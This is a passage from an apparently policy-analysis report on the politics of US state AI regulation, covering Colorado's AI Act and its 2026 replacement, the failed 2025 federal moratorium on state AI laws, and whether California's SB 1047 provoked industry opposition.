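Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed the act on May 17, 2024, setting off two years of attempts to change it before its effective date of February 2026. In April 2025 two of its sponsors, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, proposed a bill to amend it. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, the law's central requirement. The Colorado Technology Association still registered against the bill, as did a group of lawyers who represent workers, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). A Senate committee killed the bill on May 5.

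Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session in August. About 200 business leaders had written to him to raise concerns, and Attorney General Phil Weiser had called the law "really problematic", according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law Update*. Rodriguez offered a rewrite that centred on transparency. More than 100 organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence the rewrite during the six-day session, according to an Axios Denver count reported in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Witnesses from AARP, the ACLU, Consumer Reports, unions and disability groups supported the rewrite, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted changes to it, and the trade group NetChoice opposed it. Lawmakers could not agree and only moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026. Oduro (2025), in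 *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, attributed the delay to intensive lobbying, though she had testified for Rodriguez's rewrite.

By April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI had also sued the state, claiming that the act was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department joined the suit. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, so hostility to AI safety advocates was probably not the motive for xAI's suit. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, while Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, wrote that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. Both would be true if the court issued an order that the parties had agreed on.

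In March, a working group that Polis had convened on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation unanimously proposed a much narrower law. Rodriguez introduced nearly the same text on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and users | None |
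| Risk management policy and impact assessments | Users | None |
| Notice to consumers | Yes, with published statements on how companies manage the risk | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Correction of data and human review | Yes, review where feasible | Yes, on request |
| Time to fix a violation before the state sues | None guaranteed | 60 days, where a fix is possible, until 2030 |
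| Duties begin | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The 2024 act therefore never took effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes. Its replacement is now law, but its main duties have not yet begun. Business groups have asked Weiser to revisit his draft rules, partly to get more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. When Polis signed the replacement, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the xAI case could still delay it.

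Rodriguez told a Senate committee that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending. As the law's defeated sponsor, he has reason to blame money. He also cited the Trump administration's different approach to AI, and President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had named Colorado's. But Polis had doubts on the day he signed the act, months before Trump's election, so federal pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The administration's hostility came from an objection to anti-discrimination rules, which has nothing to do with campaigns about catastrophic risk.

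### A safety bill in the same state

In 2025 Colorado also considered HB25-1212, "Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence", a bill that safety groups did back. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) lists Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, and the Secure AI Project among its supporters, along with the ACLU and several unions. Ten businesses and trade groups opposed it, including TechNet, the Colorado Chamber, the state's bankers, Comcast and United Airlines. The bill stalled in the House in May.

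Nine of those ten opponents had also registered on the 2024 discrimination bill, which no safety group had worked on. The safety bill therefore added almost nobody to the opposition in Colorado. It also attracted much less attention, with fewer than 30 organizations registering on it.

The nine did take a harder line on the safety bill. In 2024, eight sought amendments to the discrimination bill and only the Denver chamber opposed it outright. In 2025, all nine opposed HB25-1212. Safety groups might have provoked this change, or the nine might have found the new bill more objectionable or easier to defeat. They may also have regretted their milder stance in 2024 once they had to deal with the resulting law. The filings list only positions and dates, so they don't show which explanation is right.

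### Industries that asked for one federal rule

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found three main purposes for preemption: to keep conflicting state laws from dividing a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its rules on the others, and to use federal expertise, as with nuclear power. Congress has usually acted when an industry feared a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule. The best time for a deal seems to be after state laws have started to conflict but before they are entrenched.

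Car regulation is a clear example of this sequence. In the early 1960s California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in response to smog in Los Angeles, and carmakers opposed them. Once the limits were in force, carmakers argued instead that California was a special case, so neither Congress nor other states needed to act. Within a few years New York, Pennsylvania and other states were considering their own limits, and carmakers then asked for national standards. In 1965 Congress gave the executive branch power to set them, and in 1967 it overrode state rules but let California seek permission to keep its own.

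The carmakers' position changed when the number of states changed. Their commercial interest in building as few versions of a car as possible explains all three positions without reference to who was campaigning for clean air. Food manufacturers similarly lobbied Congress to override state labelling laws in the late 1980s, when many states were considering bills on nutrition labels. The first Bush administration came to support a uniform rule after legislators made it strict and let states enforce it.

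Vermont's law on genetically modified food is better evidence for provocation claims. The state passed a labelling requirement in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that barred state labelling rules. The campaigners' win in Vermont therefore led to a national defeat. But the industry also feared laws in other states, since about half had similar proposals pending, and Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough others joined.

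AI companies had similar reasons to want a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states barred AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images of people made without their consent, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Little of this patchwork concerned catastrophic risk. But only Colorado had a comprehensive law, and Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos had not arrived. The AI industry asked for preemption at an earlier stage than carmakers had.

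The history of privacy law suggests that SB 1047 did not hasten the request for preemption of AI laws, as supporters of the provocation claim could argue it did. Rodriguez recalled that when Colorado became the third state with a comprehensive privacy law, opponents were already insisting on a single federal law to avoid a "hodgepodge". He has a stake in the dispute, but if he is right, technology companies asked for preemption just as early in the privacy fight, in which safety groups had no part.

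Congress has seldom overridden state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, and carmakers and food manufacturers accepted national standards in exchange for uniformity. The 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws included no federal replacement. The earlier cases therefore help explain why an industry would demand a single national rule, but not why it would demand that states be overridden with no federal rule at all.

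### What the comparison does to the estimate

If safety advocacy created the organized opposition to state AI laws, a law that safety groups ignored should have met little resistance. An observer might put the chance of a lobbying effort as large as Colorado's at 10 percent if that claim is true and 70 percent if it is false. An observer who started with a 40 percent belief in the claim should then lower it to about 9 percent [0.4 × 0.1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7)].

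The result is much weaker evidence against the claim that advocacy enlarged the opposition, because strong resistance in Colorado is compatible with still stronger resistance in California. The comparison does indicate the minimum opposition to expect without safety advocacy. Trade associations, business chambers and the largest technology companies will work to weaken or defeat a state AI law that has no link to safety groups, and they have found governors receptive, including Polis. Ned Lamont of Connecticut threatened to veto Maroney's bill in 2024, and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a similar one in 2025. Lamont and Polis are Democrats and Youngkin is a Republican, so party is unlikely to explain their positions.

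### How far the cases contaminate one another

The comparison is imperfect because the California fight affected the one in Colorado. By August 2025 the lobbyists in Colorado had seen a governor veto SB 1047 after a campaign by investors and founders. Consumer and labour groups that year accused "Big Tech and venture capital groups" of having "moved the goalposts" in the talks, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. If the California fight had taught the tech and venture capital groups to intervene in state politics, part of Colorado's opposition in 2025 was backlash against safety advocacy, and the baseline is overstated. Increasing the 10 percent in the calculation above to 40 percent to allow for this would raise the observer's estimate from 9 percent to 28.

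Some investors who opposed SB 1047 may also have been reacting to Colorado's act as much as to the California bill. Polis signed the Colorado act four days before the California Senate passed SB 1047, and a16z appealed to founders a month after that vote. If investors were reacting to both, SB 1047 provoked less of the opposition than the timing suggests. A memo or donor letter from May or June 2024 that mentioned Colorado would be good evidence of this.

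The records from April and May 2024 are the least confounded, because the investors had not yet started their public campaign and safety groups were not lobbying on the Colorado bill. They show broad but relatively mild business resistance, mostly seeking amendments. The 2025 records show a much more intense effort, but by then Encode and the Secure AI Project were lobbying the same legislature for HB25-1212.

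The two bills also affected different firms. Colorado's covered anyone who used AI to make important decisions, which is why hospitals, insurers and airlines hired lobbyists. SB 1047 would have covered a few developers, and it worried the investors who fund their competitors. Lobbyist counts from the two states therefore cover different groups. Google and Meta are a better test because both bills affected them directly. They sought amendments in Colorado and defeat in California, but that difference reflects what each bill would have required of them as well as who backed it, so it sets only an upper limit on how much opposition the safety groups' involvement added.

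## The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to that year's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. It set no national standard in place of those laws, whereas carmakers and food companies had accepted national standards in exchange for limits on state rules. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Some observers trace the attempt to California's SB 1047, which never became law. If they are right, that bill's sponsors bear part of the responsibility for an attempt to take away much of every state's power to regulate AI.

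### What the moratorium would have stopped

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on May 11. The version in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any statistical software whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, which would include many tools much older than chatbots.

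Under the ban, states could still have enforced laws that make AI easier to use, general laws that treat AI like comparable products, and laws with criminal penalties. For example, a state could have sued a company for deceiving customers with a chatbot but could not have required employers to test AI hiring software for bias. The consumer group Public Citizen found that the ban would probably have suspended more than 200 state laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, by Garrison Lovely, who co-wrote *Lies and deception*.

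The committee approved the text on May 14 after Democrats failed to remove the ban (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The House passed the full bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to IAPP, the bill's tax and spending provisions drew far more attention than the moratorium, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted to suspend state AI laws.

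### How the Senate changed it

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Senate's Byrd rule requires each provision to affect the budget in more than an incidental way, and the Senate parliamentarian judges whether it does. The House had attached the ban to $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, expected the parliamentarian to reject that version, so he tied the ban to broadband grants instead.

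| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 5 | Cruz's committee proposes to withhold $500 million in new broadband money from states that regulate AI |
| June 21 | The parliamentarian accepts a revised text, which calls the ban a "temporary pause" |
| June 26 | The parliamentarian reopens the question, and Cruz's side rewrites the text so that only states taking the new money risk their older grants |
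| By June 30 | Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agree on five years, with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses |
| July 1 | Blackburn has withdrawn her support, and the Senate removes the provision |

The dispute in late June was about how much money a state could lose. Congress had already committed $42.45 billion to BEAD, a broadband programme. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Cruz's text used $500 million, equal to 1.2 percent of that sum, to impose the ban on every state that received any BEAD money. Cruz denied this. The text of June 26 limited the threat, but a state that took even a little of the new $500 million would still have risked its whole share of the $42.45 billion.

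This pressure would have fallen hardest on Republican states. Montana and New York had broadband grants of similar size, but Lovely calculated that Montana's equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 percent. Montana would therefore have found it much harder to refuse the money, although New York was considering many more AI bills.

### Tracing the idea backward

Several groups had asked for something like the moratorium before May 2025. They complained about different laws, and their requests differed in how much state law they would have overridden.

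| Date | Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2025 | Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank | A moratorium covering, "at a minimum", state laws on frontier models, the most capable of their time; also laws like Colorado's |
| March 2025 | TechNet | A moratorium on state bills about developing frontier models, until national standards exist |
| March 2025 | a16z | A federal law overriding state restrictions on model development |
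| February 2025 | Representative Jay Obernolte, Republican of California | A national AI law that overrides state laws, to avoid repeating the experience with privacy |
| December 2024 | House task force on AI | A study of where Congress could override state law |
| September 21, 2024 | James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform | An override with no federal rules, aimed at SB 1047 and an Illinois law on AI in hiring |
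| May 29, 2024 | Thierer | A "learning period" moratorium on new state and federal AI rules, citing Colorado's law and then California's bill |
| February 21, 2024 | Thierer | A study of how to override state AI rules, with no bill named |

The March requests were comments on the AI Action Plan that the new Trump administration was preparing. Lovely found that OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws and adopt a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google wanted a single framework for frontier models, and Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules but did not ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it. TechNet came closest to what the House did by calling for a moratorium, but that moratorium would have covered only frontier models and ended when national standards arrived.

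The House task force, a bipartisan group that Obernolte co-chaired, was more cautious. Its report described preemption as complex and listed advantages of state laws, including experiments from which other governments can learn, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). Two months later, Obernolte told a conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Three months after that, he was defending a provision that would have preempted state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Guthrie credited him with an important part in drafting it, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican*.

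The earliest known proposal for an AI moratorium is Thierer's, from May 2024, which he attached to his June 4 testimony to Congress, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024). Under his plan, Congress would block new AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability while it decided which problems deserved attention. His main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Erwin, writing in The Washington Times (2024), cited the same precedent and noted that Congress could claim a subject for itself and then choose not to regulate it.

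The tax law, unlike the histories of cars and food labels, is a precedent for suspending state laws without replacing them, as Congress would have done under the 2025 proposal. But it covered a single kind of tax and initially lasted three years, while the House proposed to suspend a very wide range of laws for ten.

### The evidence that SB 1047 inspired it

Lovely wrote that SB 1047 was "likely a major inspiration" for the push to override state laws. He presented this as his own inference and named no source. He had favoured the bill, so he had no obvious motive to blame its sponsors, though its supporters may also like to think that it frightened the industry.

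Erwin's article is more direct evidence because it makes his motive clear before the veto. He published it while SB 1047 was on Governor Newsom's desk, and he opened by saying that the bill would "crush AI innovation". He praised Zoe Lofgren's letter against it and added that if letters failed, Congress could use preemption. But he also attacked the Illinois hiring law, and Lovely's account of the moratorium's origins gives him no part in it.

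After the veto, Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper told Roll Call he expected more calls for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that such calls had already begun. Some came from people who wanted members of Congress to follow through on their argument that Washington should act instead of California. These calls were for Congress to regulate AI, so they are not evidence of a campaign to leave it unregulated.

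The best evidence for Lovely's inference is the wording the trade groups chose in March 2025. TechNet had lobbied against SB 1047 and sought changes to Colorado's discrimination law, but it asked Congress only for a moratorium on bills about frontier models. a16z's request also concerned model development. SB 1047 was by far the best-known bill of that kind.

Suppose TechNet had a 50 percent chance of choosing such wording if SB 1047 was its main worry and a 20 percent chance otherwise, perhaps because a narrow request looked easier to win. Someone who had put the chance that SB 1047 was its main worry at 40 percent would then raise it to 63 percent [0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2)]. But that estimate would cover only TechNet's fears, and the committee that wrote the moratorium did not follow TechNet's wording.

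Thierer's priorities also changed. In May 2024 he named Colorado's law first and California's bill second. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), which he sent to Guthrie's committee in April 2025, five weeks before it proposed the moratorium, he put frontier models first. He described SB 1047 as a threat to innovation outside California and warned that legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts had introduced similar bills. He then said Congress "should also consider" covering laws like Colorado's. His comments show that a leading advocate of a moratorium wanted to stop imitations of SB 1047.

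### The evidence for other causes

Some of the demand for preemption seems to predate SB 1047, which weakens the claim that the bill created it. Thierer published *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution* in January 2024, 17 days before Wiener introduced the bill, though he may have known what was coming because Wiener had published an outline in September 2023. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024), from a House hearing that March, he asked Congress to override state AI laws without mentioning California's bill. One of his three main points was that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was no substitute for a national policy. Technology companies had also been asking Congress to override state privacy laws for years. Drawing on that history, Obernolte said at a hearing in May 2025 that state legislators felt "a creative ownership" over their privacy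 laws, which had kept Congress from passing one, and that a moratorium would prevent the same thing from happening with AI.

The idea of a moratorium, as distinct from preemption in general, could still have been a reaction to SB 1047, and the dates are close enough to allow it. But Colorado's law fits them at least as well:

- May 17, 2024: Governor Polis signs Colorado's AI Act and calls on Congress to override state laws like it.
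- May 20: Thierer publishes an article on how Colorado has opened the door to a patchwork.
- May 21: The California Senate passes SB 1047.
- May 29: Thierer proposes the moratorium, quoting Polis's doubts about the Colorado law.

Thierer was already warning about a patchwork of state laws the day before the California vote, and he could quote Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, in support. He may have named Colorado before California only because Colorado's bill had become law, so the order proves little. Still, Colorado's law would probably have led to a proposal for some federal override even if California had done nothing. Polis later supported the 2025 moratorium, although his spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years.

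The House text also looks more like a response to Colorado's AI law than to California's SB 1047. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy association IAPP, wrote in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* that the ban seemed to target laws like Colorado's, along with bills on hiring and on AI models. He noted that its definition of automated decision systems resembled one in draft California privacy rules. SB 1047 did not address such systems. If the committee had mainly wanted to stop copies of SB 1047, it could have used TechNet's narrower wording and faced less opposition.

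The 2024 election may have mattered more than any state law. Thierer and Erwin made their proposals while Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and neither proposal became law. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new AI policy meant to preserve American dominance, and in February Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that restricting AI would be a mistake. Republicans controlled both chambers, so they could try to pass the moratorium through reconciliation, without Democratic votes in the Senate. Guthrie said in March that the United States should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates". He may have had SB 1047 in mind, but Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier, and California had many other technology laws.

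Safety advocacy did influence the rhetoric. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organized an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Thierer begins his 2024 proposal by referring to people who want to pause AI, and responds that "the pause most needed today" is on regulation. He also complained that lawmakers were relying on science-fiction plots. This is evidence that the safety movement as a whole, not only SB 1047, annoyed him enough to influence how he presented the idea, but not that he would have accepted Colorado's law if the movement had not existed.

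### How many state bills concerned frontier safety

Supporters of the moratorium often cited the number of state bills. Thierer wrote of more than 700 federal and state proposals in May 2024, more than 900 by the end of March 2025, and more than 1,000 in May 2025. Two days before Guthrie released the text, Thierer and Kevin Frazier published the article *1,000 AI Bills*. If most of these bills had dealt with catastrophic risk, safety advocates would have created much of the patchwork that the industry complained about.

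Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, compared two ways of counting:

| What was counted | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| State bills on AI active in 2025, in a Vanderbilt University database | 1,065 | 219 |
| State bills setting broad AI rules for private companies, in IAPP's tracker, July 2025 | 56 | 6 |

The larger count includes every AI bill, even those that only set up a task force or provided money. Dean Ball, who supported limits on state AI laws and was then working in the White House, also thought only a few dozen of the bills amounted to real regulation. State legislatures consider nearly 250,000 bills in a session, so AI bills made up about 0.4 percent.

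Neither count separates frontier safety bills from those on other subjects, but there were clearly few of them. Thierer named bills in three states in April 2025. Adding Colorado's HB25-1212 and California's SB 53, which then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing, makes five, or about 0.5 percent of the larger count. Even if three more bills were missed for every one counted here, the share would be under 2 percent. The five would be 9 percent of IAPP's 56. None of them was law when the Senate voted. A moratorium in force that day would have suspended state laws on deepfakes, hiring and election advertising, but none on catastrophic risk.

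The industry's complaint about the number of state AI laws was therefore mostly about laws that safety groups had not sought. But a developer might reasonably fear one bill that made it liable for disasters, such as SB 1047, more than 50 bills about deepfakes, and the trade groups' March requests suggest that several did. The count of laws is strong evidence that safety groups did not cause the patchwork, but much weaker evidence about what led a16z or Meta to act.

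### Was it a tactic that got out of hand?

Two people who worked against the moratorium gave Lovely other accounts of its origin. A political consultant said technology companies facing AI bills in several states had coordinated to have the idea introduced, hoping to make legislators elsewhere doubt that their own bills would survive. A technology lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from a16z, not the largest companies. The lobbyist said bigger firms had wanted the same thing but thought asking would look greedy, while a16z was less experienced and asked for everything.

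Obernolte's later account is compatible with the consultant's. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he called the provision "a messaging amendment" that its supporters had not expected to get out of committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. Expectations were also low at the time. An expert told The Markup (2025) that the Byrd rule made the provision unlikely to pass, and Representative Kathy Castor told Privacy Daily that most people expected the Senate to reject it.

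All three had reasons to tell the story this way. The consultant and the lobbyist spoke anonymously and were working against the provision, so blaming a16z may have suited them. By 2026 Obernolte was seeking support for a new federal law, and describing the provision's 99–1 defeat as a misunderstanding helped him. His account also leaves out some preparation. A week before the House committee voted, Cruz asked technology executives at a hearing whether they would support a "10-year learning period", Thierer's phrase. Zweifel-Keegan concluded that Republicans in the two chambers had been coordinating. The Republicans may have planned the message carefully while expecting the provision to fail.

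Public records support only part of the claim about a16z. In February 2025 the firm published a paper on the roles of Congress and the states in AI policy. But in March it asked Congress to override state rules on model development, a much narrower measure than the House proposed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, answering Cruz, said he wasn't sure what a ten-year learning period meant, although he liked the idea of a single light federal approach. This fits the lobbyist's view that OpenAI did not start the effort. But by June the large companies were supporting the ban. Lovely cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was promoting it, and American Edge, a group that Meta funds, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for it.

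If a16z did start the push for a ban, the case for SB 1047 as a cause is stronger, because the firm led the campaign against that bill and warned in 2024 that other states would copy it. The consultant named a16z and Meta as the most aggressive opponents of state safety laws. If the idea came mainly from the lawmakers and Thierer, the case is weaker, because their public reasons concerned privacy, Colorado and the number of bills. Messages between a16z and Guthrie's staff from the winter of 2024–25 would help settle this, especially any about which state laws to stop. If they were mostly about Colorado and hiring rules, SB 1047 would look like one grievance among several.

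SB 1047 probably did not cause the attempt. Republicans who wanted preemption could follow the model of the privacy fight, cite Colorado's law as an example and use the method Thierer had proposed, and they had a new majority to vote for it. SB 1047 probably made some companies push harder, and it helped put frontier models at the top of TechNet's and Thierer's lists. How much harder the companies pushed is unknown because, as Lovely found, they preferred to work through trade associations and groups that do not disclose their donors.

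### Who defeated it

All but one senator voted to remove the moratorium, including Republicans who had supported it, so the final vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) argued that the moratorium failed because of its drafting and the limits of reconciliation, and that many senators still wanted to override state laws. Cruz promised to try again. How the opponents got their first 51 votes is therefore more useful evidence than the final count.

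If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republican votes would have been enough. By June 26 Lovely could name five Republicans who had objected or expressed concern: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott. Axios (2025) reported that Hawley's office had confirmed on June 9 that he would write an amendment with Democrats. Outside the Senate, dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did the House Freedom Caucus and the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general had written to Congress in May to defend state laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software and scam calls.

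Most Republicans who gave reasons cited states' rights, children's safety or dislike of large technology companies. They also had their own states' laws to protect. Winters and Weiland found that states Trump won in 2024 passed 136 of the 219 AI bills signed in 2025, or 62 percent. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene was an exception. She cited states' rights but also said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. She had already voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium.

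AI safety groups joined a much larger opposition. Demand Progress, a technology policy group, organized a letter from more than 140 civil society organizations. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, sent its own letter. Castor read it aloud at the committee meeting, along with letters from Consumer Reports and the children's group Common Sense Media. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the ban and employed Jason Van Beek, who had worked on the 2004 Senate campaign of John Thune, now the majority leader, and then spent two decades as a senior Senate aide. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which belongs to TechNet, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*.

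The safety groups' clearest contribution was to explain what the text would do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) described how the House and Senate versions differed. On June 23 Axios (2025) quoted Doug Calidas, the group's head of government affairs, warning that the new wording let the administration withdraw existing broadband grants and restore them only if states accepted the pause. Three days later the parliamentarian reopened the question and Cruz's side narrowed the text. Calidas may have helped bring this about, but Cantwell was making the same argument from a much better position as the committee's senior Democrat.

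In a June 26 memo for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained why a court would probably read the ban as covering all the broadband money. When Blackburn and Cruz reached their compromise, the institute warned that the deal's exceptions for children's safety and people's voices would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, because those laws would still have to pass a new test of whether they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal soon afterward. This is the most plausible point at which a group concerned with advanced AI could have changed the result.

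But Blackburn had given much the same reason at a hearing on deepfakes in May, when she said that Tennessee needed its law protecting artists' voices and images and that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a national law. When she abandoned the compromise, she repeated that argument and added that the provision could let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. It is unclear why she accepted a compromise with Cruz and then dropped it so quickly. Music industry and children's groups had at least as much reason as the institute to call her office. Her staff's records from the last weekend of June could show whose analysis they were reading.

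Safety groups helped to defeat the moratorium, but the evidence suggests it would have failed even without them. It needed the votes of almost every Republican senator, and at least five had objections that did not depend on the safety groups' arguments. The groups would deserve more credit if the Blackburn compromise had been the only obstacle left, since a little extra pressure might then have decided the outcome. Even then, they were working alongside state officials and consumer groups who had much more influence with Republicans.

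The industry may also have lost support among Democrats because of the attempt. In 2024 Nancy Pelosi and other national Democrats helped stop SB 1047. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the consultant told Lovely that the bill's supporters had expected the state's two Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, to urge Governor Hochul to veto it. Neither had taken a position, even privately, and the consultant thought this was because the moratorium had made it embarrassing for a Democrat to oppose a state AI law. Kohler also wrote in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban* (2025) that Meta, Google and OpenAI might "have explaining to do in state capitals". Hochul signed the act that December.

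## The White House against state AI laws, October 2025 to 2026

In the earlier cases, opponents of AI laws mostly complained about costs, kill switches or conflicting state rules. But in October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a safety advocate by name. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also accused the company of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to its own advantage, usually at competitors' expense.

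Sacks was replying to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published the day before. Clark compared people facing AI to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light comes on, the shapes turn out to be "true creatures". He said he was "deeply afraid" and urged his audience to tell far more people what worried them and to listen to unions, churches and the public. He mentioned no state law, but he did say that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to win regulation through fear.

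Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which listed a $200 million defense agreement and other work for the government. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had opposed only one proposed provision, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He said it had supported California's SB 53, the 2025 disclosure law, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

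### Testing the accusation against the dates

Anthropic did not back SB 1047 until August 21, 2024, six months after Wiener introduced it. Even then, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). If Anthropic had been principally responsible for the wave of state bills, its support should have come before most of them.

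Anthropic's next endorsement, of SB 53, also came late, on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill (Anthropic, 2025). Wiener had added the bill's main disclosure duties in July, the same month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described similar bills in New York and Michigan. By the time of the endorsement, state legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills that year, only a handful of them about frontier models. Taken literally, Sacks's claim therefore fails a hoop test.

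A weaker version of the backlash claim holds up. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, and Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies, so its involvement began before its public endorsement. Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium, which would have suspended laws the company had never endorsed, but it was a small part of the coalition that defeated the moratorium.

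The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other developers "already follow", so the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that published little. The difference in cost may be small, though. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) wrote that xAI complied by publishing a "barebones" safety framework.

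Sacks's argument about startups was weaker, because SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei slightly overstated this when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the revenue minimum defines only "large" frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would still have some duties, but few startups can afford to train one.

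### How to weigh what opponents say about their motives

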